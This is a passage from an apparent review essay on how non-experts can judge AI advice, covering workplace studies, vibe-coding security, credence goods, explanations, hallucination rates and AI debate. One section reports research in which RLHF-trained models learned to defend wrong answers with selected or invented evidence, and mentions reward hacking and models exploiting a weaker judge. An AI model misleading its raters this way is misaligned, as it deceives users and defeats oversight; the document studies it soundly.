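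Interdisciplinary researchers in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) found AI most useful in the field they knew less well. In their main field, 80% rated their confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher, compared with 27% in their second field. One participant said that AI revealed little new in a familiar field but brought up unknown concepts in language processing, and explained, "after I know there's a thing, I can do some search." The participant then used ordinary research skills to check what the AI had brought up. These reports of usefulness do not show that participants understood their second field correctly.

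### Where novices gained most

Two well-known studies found that AI helped the least skilled workers most, and Autor relies on both. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could edit or ignore them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

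In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails. ChatGPT cut the time they needed by 40% and raised the quality of their writing by 18%. People who had written poorly without it gained the most.

These gains count against any version of the objection that says novices cannot benefit from advice they could not have produced. The customer-support result is especially strong because it comes from real work over many months. But the agents were learning their own job, and the professionals were writing the kind of text they already wrote. Neither study put people into an occupation they had not trained for, so neither directly tests expertise democratization.

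Both tasks also made judgement easy or unnecessary. A support agent who suggests a fix often learns within minutes whether it worked, because the customer is still there. The assistant had also learned from past conversations about recurring problems, including conversations handled by the company's best agents. In the writing tasks, ChatGPT's first draft was often good enough to submit with little change, and the writer could read all of it before submitting it. A weak writer could therefore produce better work just by accepting the draft.

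Whether novices or experts gain more from AI can also depend on the outcome measured. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research on founders, cites a study by Cao and Bhatia in which AI gave people more encouragement to start a business if they had no management experience or advanced business education. It also cites a study by Heller and Asam in which AI increased start-up funding more for founders with more technical or managerial expertise. AI may make it easier for novices to start something without making them as good at it as experts.

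### Consultants misled by a plausible answer

A third experiment from the same period also shows what can happen when the AI is worse than the person. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On tasks about developing a new shoe, which suited the model, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better answers. Those who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, compared with 17% for the rest.

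For another task, the researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, but remarks in the interviews showed how to correct the figures. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with between 60% and 70% of those with it. Among those with AI, consultants trained to use the model did no better than those without training.

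These consultants were working in their own field, and most of their colleagues could solve the problem unaided, so the failure did not come from a lack of domain knowledge. They had no sign that this task differed from those the AI excelled at, and its wrong recommendations were well written. A current model would probably solve that case, but people would still have trouble recognizing the tasks a new model gets wrong, because a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI.

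### Software by people who cannot program

Building software is now the most common way for people without training to do work that used to require a specialist. In vibe coding, a person describes a program in ordinary language and leaves most of the programming to an AI. The term originally meant doing this without trying to understand the code, according to Jha and colleagues (2026) in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*. Its use now ranges from professional developers who review the AI's code to non-programmers who build whole applications by conversation on platforms such as Bolt and Replit.

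Anyone can easily check part of the result. A florist who asks an AI for a website that takes orders can place a test order, see whether it arrives and ask the AI to fix the date if it is wrong. This requires no programming knowledge, and each fix takes minutes. But the website may also let customers read other people's names and addresses by changing a number in the web address. The florist won't find this flaw by placing orders, because the site works correctly when used as intended. The florist would have to know that such flaws exist to look for one.

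The available evidence fits this division between what users can see and what they cannot. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) collected 518 first-hand accounts of building software with AI from 101 sources outside academic publishing. People without a software background could build usable applications quickly. But many skipped testing, trusted the code without question or asked the AI to check its own work, and the review describes a new group of developers who can build a program but cannot debug it. People who post about their projects may not be typical, so the accounts show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

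Another paper with the main title *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) studied technical debt, or shortcuts in code that cause trouble later. It ran an automated security scanner on seven early products and found weaknesses in several. The paper also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which nearly half of AI-generated code contained vulnerabilities, with rates of 38% to 45% for Python, C# and JavaScript and above 70% for Java. These figures describe code from models available in 2025 or earlier, and they do not compare it with what professional programmers would have written. They measure the flaws a non-programmer would need to catch, but not how many non-programmers miss.

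A test of short pieces of code can miss flaws in whole applications. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that an AI building an entire program also decides how it is organised and which users and components to trust. In the florist's case, the AI chose whether the server would check who was asking for an order. Someone who does not know that this was a decision cannot review it, and may put the application online without anyone else reviewing it.

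People with some technical training are better able to judge AI output, but checking it takes time. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) studied system administrators, who keep an organisation's computers and networks running. With AI, they could complete advanced tasks without the usual years of practice and troubleshooting. They also did intensive manual checking, which the new expectations of their productivity did not include. An employer who counts only the finished tasks may conclude that AI has removed the need for expertise, when workers are still using what expertise they have to check the output.

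### What the successful cases have in common

Four features help to explain why AI let people do better work in some of these cases and not in others.

| Case | How good the AI's advice was | Whether the worker could see the result | Whether a mistake could be undone | Distance from the worker's own job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Good on common problems | Often, within minutes | Usually | None |
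| Short writing tasks | Good | Yes, by reading the draft | Yes, before sending it | None |
| Articles at IG | Good enough for outlines, less so for finished articles | Partly | Yes, before publication | None to large |
| Consultants' investment case | Poor | No | Often not, once the money is spent | None |
| Care plans in Nigeria | 53% of recommendations brought plans closer to the physician's | Rarely | Sometimes | One level up |
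| Clinics in Kenya | 92% of serious warnings mostly or fully appropriate | Rarely during the visit | Sometimes | None |
| Software by non-programmers | Working programs, often with security flaws | Behaviour yes, security no | Code yes, leaked data no | Large |

The distance between a task and the worker's own job seems to matter most when the worker has to improve on what the AI offers, as in the finished articles at IG. When the AI's answer needs no changes, an outsider can use it too. Distance does not fully explain the pattern, since the AI made the consultants less accurate in their own field, and people who cannot program at all have built working applications.

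Accuracy and visible results can partly make up for each other. An AI that is nearly always right needs little checking, and one that is often wrong may still be useful if its errors show at once and the worker can try again. The florist's order form is of the second kind, since a dozen failed attempts take only an afternoon. The Nigerian care plans had neither advantage. Nearly half of the recommendations did not clearly help by the physician's standard, and a worker who added a useless test or left out a medicine would usually not have found out.

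The harm a mistake does depends on whether it can be undone. A support agent can apologise for a wrong answer and send a better one, but a child who goes home with an undetected heart defect may not come back in time. So even if AI raises accuracy by the same amount in two jobs, it may be wise to give one of them to less-trained workers but not the other.

These comparisons are rough because the cases differ in many ways. Only the IG experiment, which was small, varied the distance between occupations while keeping the task the same. The consultant experiment compared tasks that suited the AI with one that did not, but the tasks also differed in other ways. No study here varied how soon workers could see their results, although an experimenter could do so fairly easily, for example by giving half of a group of health workers the laboratory results the same day and giving the other half none.

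The features also vary within a single job. A rapid malaria test gives a community health worker a visible result before the patient leaves, and that result points to the standard treatment. A worker deciding whether a tired patient needs a blood test has no such result to use, and in Kano the workers, the AI and the physicians all missed most cases of anaemia.

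## What can help a non-expert judge

A health worker who can't tell which of an AI's recommendations are sound may still be able to judge how far to trust the AI. People often do this with human experts. Few patients can assess a surgeon's reasoning, but they can ask how often the surgeon has done the operation and how those patients fared.

### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence:

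1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
2. whether further experts agree
3. what other experts think of this one, including formal credentials
4. the expert's interests and biases
5. the expert's track record

Goldman thought laypeople might notice that one expert answers every objection while the other dodges, even if they can't follow the arguments because the premises are often as technical as the conclusion. In a person, answering every objection is some evidence of expertise, since it is hard to talk fluently about kidney disease without having studied it. But a language model writes fluently about kidney disease whether or not its answer is right. If it gives a polished defence of 99% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones, a polished defence should barely change the reader's opinion of whether an answer is right.

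A second adviser's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence. If one AI is right 90% of the time, and a second agrees with 95% of its right answers but repeats only 10% of its errors, an answer they agree on has about a 99% chance of being right. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, the chance is only about 94%. Shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

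An AI's pass in a medical licensing exam is a weaker credential than a doctor's licence, which also requires years of supervised practice and which a medical board can take away. Non-experts can also consider who gains from the advice. A chatbot earns no salary, but the company that runs it may earn more when users feel satisfied, come back or buy something. These interests can be hard to see. Although patients know that surgeons are paid to operate, shoppers can't see what a retailer has told its shopping assistant to recommend.

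Goldman put most hope in track records, because outsiders can check some expert claims once the event has happened. Predicting an eclipse takes astronomy, for example, but anyone can see whether it happens. AI models have longer track records than any surgeon, because developers and outside firms run standard tests on them, called benchmarks. But benchmarks test other people's questions, and in the Oxford trial the models' high exam scores did not lead to similarly good results for their users. Users can also keep their own records by asking questions whose answers they can soon check, such as tomorrow's train times, but correct answers to those are weak evidence that the same model is right about a pension.

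### Services whose quality stays hidden

Economists have studied a similar problem since Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) coined the term credence goods for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose mechanic has replaced a part usually never learns whether the old one would have lasted. The mechanic can therefore do too much work, do too little, or charge for work that nobody did.

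In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter set up laboratory markets in which sellers knew whether a buyer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, but buyers did not. Making sellers liable for insufficient treatment improved the outcome a great deal. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received or letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Liability removed the buyers' need to judge rather than improving their judgment, because a seller who undertreated them broke the rules of the market.

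Liability could do the same for AI advice. If a company promised to pay for the harm its tax chatbot caused, a user could act on the advice without knowing tax law, as long as they knew the company could pay. The price of such a promise would also provide an estimate of the AI's accuracy on the questions customers actually ask, which a benchmark doesn't give. If an insurer charged $2 per answer to cover mistakes that cost $1,000 each, it would presumably expect fewer than one mistake in 500 answers.

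A professional's signature works in a similar way. A pharmacist who signs off an AI's dosing advice risks their licence if it is wrong, and the patient can rely on the signature without checking the dose. The pharmacist is better able to check the advice than the patient, but this takes the pharmacist's time, and they may still approve it too readily.

Liability helps, however, only if somebody discovers the harm and traces it to the advice, which is a particular problem for credence goods. A wrong drug dose that puts a child in hospital will probably be noticed. The Kano patients whose anaemia everyone missed would not have known to complain, and neither would a shopkeeper whose profits rose by 15% when they could have risen by 28%.

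### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Most research on helping users has tried to improve the advice itself, usually by adding an explanation, rather than the institutions around it. Explanations are meant to help users spot bad reasoning, but results have been mixed. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation helps a person decide better only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

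An explanation can help a non-expert judge an AI's answer when checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem. For example, finding the way out of a large maze takes a while, but if an AI names an exit and draws the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) used mazes like this in a series of experiments with 731 people. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. They helped little when the maze was easy enough for people to solve themselves or when the explanation was hard to follow.

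People also need less incentive to check AI advice when checking is faster. The clerk who reviewed insurance claims needed a bonus of about $333 to make a four-minute check worthwhile when the AI was wrong on 1% of claims. If the AI quoted the policy clause next to the disputed item, and this cut the check to 24 seconds without changing how many errors the clerk caught, the necessary bonus would fall to about $33. An explanation that took four minutes to read would leave the bonus at about $333, however good it was.

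Non-experts often can't do the task themselves, so even a slow way to check the AI's answer would help. But checking may require the same knowledge as doing the task. An AI might explain that a mole could be cancerous because its border is irregular, but the reader has to know what counts as irregular. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, written explanations of this kind made laypeople follow the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

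An explanation can also misreport how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates plausibility, which is whether an explanation makes sense to a reader, from faithfulness, which is whether it matches the model's decision process. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may give the reader unjustified confidence. Faithfulness matters when a user wants to predict where else the model will fail, but it matters less for checking a single answer. For example, a line drawn through a maze is just as easy to check if the model found the exit some other way.

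### Evidence next to the answer

An AI can also show the documents its answer is based on. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence and explanations in an experiment with 208 members of the public. Each participant saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, and two boxes opened to show the documents it had used. One group got no further explanation, one got a written case for the verdict, and one got a written account of what made the AI more or less certain. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research.

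| | No explanation | Case for the verdict | Account of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people relied on the AI. Participants doubted 64% of the wrong verdicts and 27% of the right ones. Because they doubted wrong verdicts about 2.4 times as often as right ones, reversing every doubted verdict would improve on the AI only if it was right less than about 71% of the time. In the experiment, it was right half the time because the researchers had chosen the claims to produce that rate. The doubts were still useful, since participants could respond to them by asking for more research instead of reversing the verdict.

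Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence allowed people to judge the AI well. That may be true, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. It does show that people will read evidence if it is close at hand, since only three of the 208 participants never opened a document. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people followed them between 10% and 28% of the time.

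In one of those studies, listing sources with answers reduced overreliance, even though participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had picked the sources for quality, so participants may have taken a respectable name as a sign that the answer was sound. That shortcut fails when a model cites a respectable page that does not support what it wrote.

The participants in the fact-checking experiment also had an advantage that ordinary users lack. The researchers told them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable and removed the names of the sources. Some participants tried to guess the sources anyway. Others trusted documents that contained statistics, although statistics can be made up as easily as other claims.

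*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three questions a user has to ask about an answer based on documents: whether the answer follows from what the system retrieved, whether the system retrieved the right things, and whether those things are true. A careful reader with no training can often answer the first. The second is harder because the user has to notice what is missing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why spinach is good for gout, and the system looks up gout but fails to recognise spinach as a food. A table on the screen lists what the system looked up, but the user will notice the error only if they think to look for a missing row.

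Lee and colleagues built a tool that shows users the evidence before the answer and lets them correct the search. Six people with experience in food science tried it. They traced some errors to their source and used their own knowledge to recognise that the database was incomplete. But if the retrieved material lacked a fact that the user didn't know either, nothing on the screen could reveal the gap. A non-expert knows less about the subject, so will miss more of these gaps.

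### Stated confidence and models that guess

A user who can't check an answer could still use a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. If answers marked 95% are right 95% of the time, the user only needs to decide how much risk to accept and take any answer riskier than that to an expert.

People respond to confidence scores. Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below. They gained nothing from this, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. The windmill verdict, for example, was correct but had a stated certainty of 31%. People will follow a confidence score whether or not it predicts accuracy, so someone has to test the score before users see it.

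The simplest statement of uncertainty is an admission of not knowing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures how often models make one. Its test consists of hard factual questions. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, had 6,000 of them on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

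hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

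These rates leave out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes the share of right answers and a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. Readers can use these to work out what a user would see on 100 of the test's questions.

| Model (effort setting) | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Share right, among right and wrong answers |
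|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most right answers, but it is also the most likely to guess when it lacks the right answer. Compared with Gemini 4 Argon, it gives 31 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. An expert who would notice most of the wrong answers should clearly prefer Fable. Someone who would notice none of them should prefer Argon only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. This is unlikely in a pub quiz but could easily be true of advice about drug interactions.

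Developers can change how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate also depends on settings that few users think about. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon guesses less at medium effort (4%) than at high effort (11%). The test questions are deliberately hard, so all these models are right more often on everyday ones, but the guessing carries over. Most leading models still answer about half of the questions they can't get right as if they could, and a non-expert gets no signal when this happens.

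### Answering first

If people lean towards whatever they see first, one remedy is to make them answer before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists call a step like this, which interrupts quick acceptance, a cognitive forcing function. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people, including one that asked for a first answer and one that made people wait. The designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people disliked the ones that worked best, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

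Answering before seeing the AI's advice helps experts preserve an independent opinion, which the AI might otherwise change. The MASAI radiologists read the images before looking at the software's marks. A layperson's first answer is often a guess, and committing to it may lead them to defend it against better advice. It is more useful as a check for misunderstandings. A parent who expected "wait and see" and gets "go to hospital" learns that either they or the AI has misunderstood something, and can go back over what they told it. The evidence-first design in *VArify* may suit non-experts better, because it has them look at evidence before the AI's answer appears but doesn't require them to come up with their own.

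### Warnings

Nearly every chatbot carries a notice that it can make mistakes. Because the same notice applies to every answer, it can't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. The health workers in Kano had received such a warning and still rejected good and bad recommendations at almost the same rate.

A general warning can do harm. Suppose it leads a user to doubt 60% of wrong answers instead of 40%, and 15% of right answers instead of 10%. If the AI is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions and the user reverses every doubted answer, the user loses 5 points of accuracy without the warning and 7.5 with it. To help such a user, a warning has to appear much more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

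*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial mentioned earlier, tested a warning of that kind. Qazi and co-authors gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and then a percentage and a coloured light for each case.

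The percentage was the average rating that three language models from different developers gave the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green that it was 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and the three models gave 90%, 70% and 50%, the average of 70% would produce a red light.

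Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, given that planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the team's previous trial. The physicians saw both signals together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure helped or only the coloured light did.

The lights may help less in ordinary use. The errors in the trial were planted, and the other models had no particular reason to share them. The same was true of the second AI that people consulted in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may well make it too and turn the light green. Repeating the trial with natural errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

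A user can also act on a red light. A physician can reconsider the symptoms. A patient can't reason through the case, but can take it to a doctor.

### Answers trained to win approval

All these aids rest on the assumption that nothing has shaped how the AI's errors look, but training may make the errors harder to see. Developers commonly improve language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. If the raters can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, the training rewards whatever looks right to them.

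Wen and co-authors tested how training a model on human feedback affects people's ability to judge its answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge each answer, before and after the model was trained, and compared the judgements with the correct answers. The model got no better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming. After training, the model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with consistent arguments that contained subtle errors of reasoning. The researchers used standard training methods to see whether the problem would arise without anyone intending it.

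The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show how large the effect is in current ones. But the same mechanism arises with any model whose raters are easier to persuade than to inform, as non-experts generally are. It also makes Goldman's first and fourth criteria work against the user, because the arguments come from a process that rewarded the user's approval.

### Setting a second AI against the first

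One AI might be able to expose a wrong answer that another has made convincing. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, each trying to win over a judge who knows less than either. The proposal depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the model with the true answer an advantage. The judge would only need to follow the point that decides the dispute, even without knowing the subject.

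"AI safety via debate" first describes an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI agents, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns choosing pixels to show the judge, a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture. The judge identified 89% of digits correctly, compared with 59% when the six pixels were chosen at random.

Early trials with people gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a story they hadn't read. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters access to the story and marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges were then right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. This is encouraging for cases where the judge could have answered alone if given the text. A patient, however, can usually look up the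 facts about a disease but doesn't know how to interpret them.

Two later trials come closer to that situation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among those who saw a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who heard from a single AI adviser. The benefit was greatest for people who already held mainstream views, although the method is meant to correct mistaken ones.

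In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on scientific and technical subjects that few people know about. About half started with a false general belief about their subject, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides.

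Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged a debate alone. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. This contrast is only weak evidence that debate helps. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so its score would have risen by nearly 9 points even if the debate had left everyone guessing. With about 90 people, a final score of 57.6% is also compatible with guessing. The evidence is stronger when we add the participants who read a debate before discussing it in a group. Together, the two groups were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, which chance is unlikely to explain.

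The single adviser was also unusual because the researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time and told it to persuade. Such an adviser can't raise average accuracy by being convincing, whereas a real chatbot usually argues for the answer its developers have trained it to get right. Someone with access to an AI that is right 90% of the time would do far better to accept its answers than to judge debates with 61% accuracy. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how often the AI is right, or when there is reason to suspect that it misleads.

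Some of the smaller results would help an organisation use debate with lay judges. People who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time. They made up just over a quarter of the sample, so the rest could have passed their cases to someone else. A vote among several people who had read the debate separately, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss it afterwards did not improve accuracy.

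### When the wrong side is more persuasive

The objection to debate is that the better arguer wins, and may be wrong. A model defending a false claim can say whatever the judge will find attractive, while its opponent has to defend the truth, which may be dull or complicated. The model defending the false claim can also make its argument so long that even its opponent has trouble finding the flaw.

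Carro and colleagues found some evidence from AI judges that a panel needs members who make different mistakes. They formed panels of three copies of the same model, instructed some to start from a true belief and others from a false one, and let them discuss a debate they had read. An outnumbered judge gave way 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, to 18.7% when the judge was right and 25.8% when it was wrong. Discussion also made mixed panels of seven more accurate, but not panels of seven copies. These judges were language models with assigned beliefs, so the result may not hold for people.

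Replacing the lay judge with a cheaper AI does not avoid the problem either. When the AI judges were not assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

Another arrangement has one model answer and a second, the critic, look for faults. If the critic must always attack, the attack alone is no evidence that the answer is wrong, and the user has to judge whether the criticism is any good. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic may agree instead, on tasks such as programming where the judge can see both the problem and the proposed answer. Its disagreement is then a warning even to someone who can't follow the reasons. But the warning can be false. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI critic for computer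 code also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, but they were contractors who could read code.

Researchers have since applied debate to the problem that Wen and co-authors described, using it to train models rather than to advise users. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and co-authors (2026) in which models got better at mathematics by debating before a weaker AI judge, though they also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton and co-authors, as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high rating without doing the task well. That paper compared debate with ordinary training in which an AI does the rating.

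Lay users could borrow a rule from the instructions for the AI judge in that study. The judge must ignore persuasive language and mark a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the model might cite results that do not exist. Users who applied this rule to everyday advice would treat any claim they could neither follow nor look up as unsupported, however well it fit the rest of the answer. They would reject a good deal of sound advice, and they would have to be able to tell which claims they could neither follow nor look up.

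## What a person still needs to know, and how it is learned

Users need some knowledge of their own, whatever aids come with the advice. This residual expertise has seven parts, each of which supports one step in using advice.

| Part | Step it serves | Kind of knowledge | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which facts to report | Describing the problem | Domain | People in the Oxford trial left out symptoms that mattered |
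| Recognising an implausible answer | Noticing errors | Domain | More experienced radiologists and residents followed fewer wrong suggestions |
| Holding contextual information | Weighing | The particular case | Radiologists did better with the patient's history |
| Repairing a wrong answer | Choosing | Domain | Outsiders at IG matched specialists on outlines but not always on finished articles |
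| Carrying out the action | Carrying out | Manual skill | Single cases only |
| Knowing one's own accuracy and the tool's | Weighing | Oneself and the tool | Studies of confidence, described below |
| Knowing when to escalate | Choosing | Domain and tool | Lay fact-checkers asked for more research more often when the AI's verdict was wrong |

The evidence is strongest for contextual information, because Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied whether radiologists saw the patient's history. To study how people recognize implausible answers, researchers have mostly compared more and less experienced people, who differ in several of these kinds of knowledge at once. The evidence for manual skill is mainly examples, such as Autor's example of the catheter.

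Not every user needs all of this knowledge. If the AI asks the user questions, the user needs to know less about which facts matter, and someone who passes every doubtful answer to an expert never has to correct one.

### An antibiotic for a child with a cough

Suppose a health worker is seeing a two-year-old with a cough, and an AI recommends the antibiotic amoxicillin for pneumonia. The worker has to tell the AI the child's weight and breathing rate, whether the lower chest sinks in with each breath, and which medicines the child has already had. The worker can learn this list in a course of a few days, and the AI can prompt for each item. Judging whether the chest is sinking in takes practice with sick children, alongside someone who already knows what it looks like.

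Some implausible answers are easy to recognise. International guidelines treat 40 or more breaths a minute as fast at this age, so a diagnosis of pneumonia should seem odd if the worker counted 28 and the chest looked normal. But a child with asthma may also breathe fast. If the AI then diagnoses pneumonia, its answer fits the rule from the course but may still be wrong, and recognising the error takes clinical experience.

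The parent may mention that the child has been taking leftover capsules since Monday, or that the family lives a day's walk away. Anyone can hear this, but the worker also has to realise that the capsules may be hiding how ill the child is, and that advice to come back if the child gets worse is no use to this family.

Some wrong answers are easier to correct than others. If the AI gives the dose for a 20-kilogram child but the patient weighs 11, the worker can find the right dose in a printed table. If the diagnosis is wrong, the worker has to know what else makes a small child breathe fast, such as malaria or severe anaemia, and how to tell these apart, which is too much to teach in a short course. Similarly, a worker can learn in an afternoon to measure out syrup and show a parent how to give it, but putting a drip into a very sick child takes supervised practice.

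The worker can't learn the AI's accuracy from their own patients, because most children with a cough recover whatever treatment they get. Someone else has to measure it. Workers could then learn from a single sheet that the tool is, say, reliable on doses but poor at separating bacterial from viral infections. The worker's own accuracy is easier to measure, since a supervisor could count breaths in the same 20 children as the worker and compare the counts.

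A short course can also teach people when to seek expert help in the most dangerous cases. A child who cannot drink, has had convulsions or is hard to wake needs a hospital, whatever the AI recommends. This list will miss a child who has none of these signs but would still worry an experienced nurse.

A short course can cover roughly what fits on a card, including much of the care for a child with a cough. The Nigerian health workers struggled to judge the AI's recommendations despite their three-year diplomas, which suggests that we shouldn't expect a short course to achieve more.

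### Experience with the task and seniority

Studies that compare people by years in practice mix these parts together. *Friend or Foe?* (Wang, Gao and Agarwal, 2019) separates them for medical coders, who turn patients' charts into standard codes. The researchers built an AI for the job, studied its use at a publicly traded company, and looked separately at how much of the specific task each coder had done and how senior the coder was.

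Coders with more experience of the task gained more from the AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the second result to senior coders' lower trust in the AI, which probably came from their broader responsibilities. In INFORMS's announcement of the published version, *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), they add that senior workers were more sensitive to the AI's imperfections. So senior coders apparently gained less because they relied on the AI too little, not because they lacked knowledge.

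The first result conflicts with the customer-support study, in which newer agents gained most, possibly because agents could often send a suggested reply unchanged, whereas coders may have had to check each code against the chart. Senior coders who distrusted the AI may also have prevented errors that the coder study did not capture, because it measured productivity. The study also did not assign experience at random, and coders who were bad at the task may have left before doing much of it.

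Even so, a hospital choosing people to check an AI should probably ask how many similar cases they have handled, as well as how long they have worked there. The residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation resisted misleading estimates even though they were still in training.

### Knowing one's own accuracy

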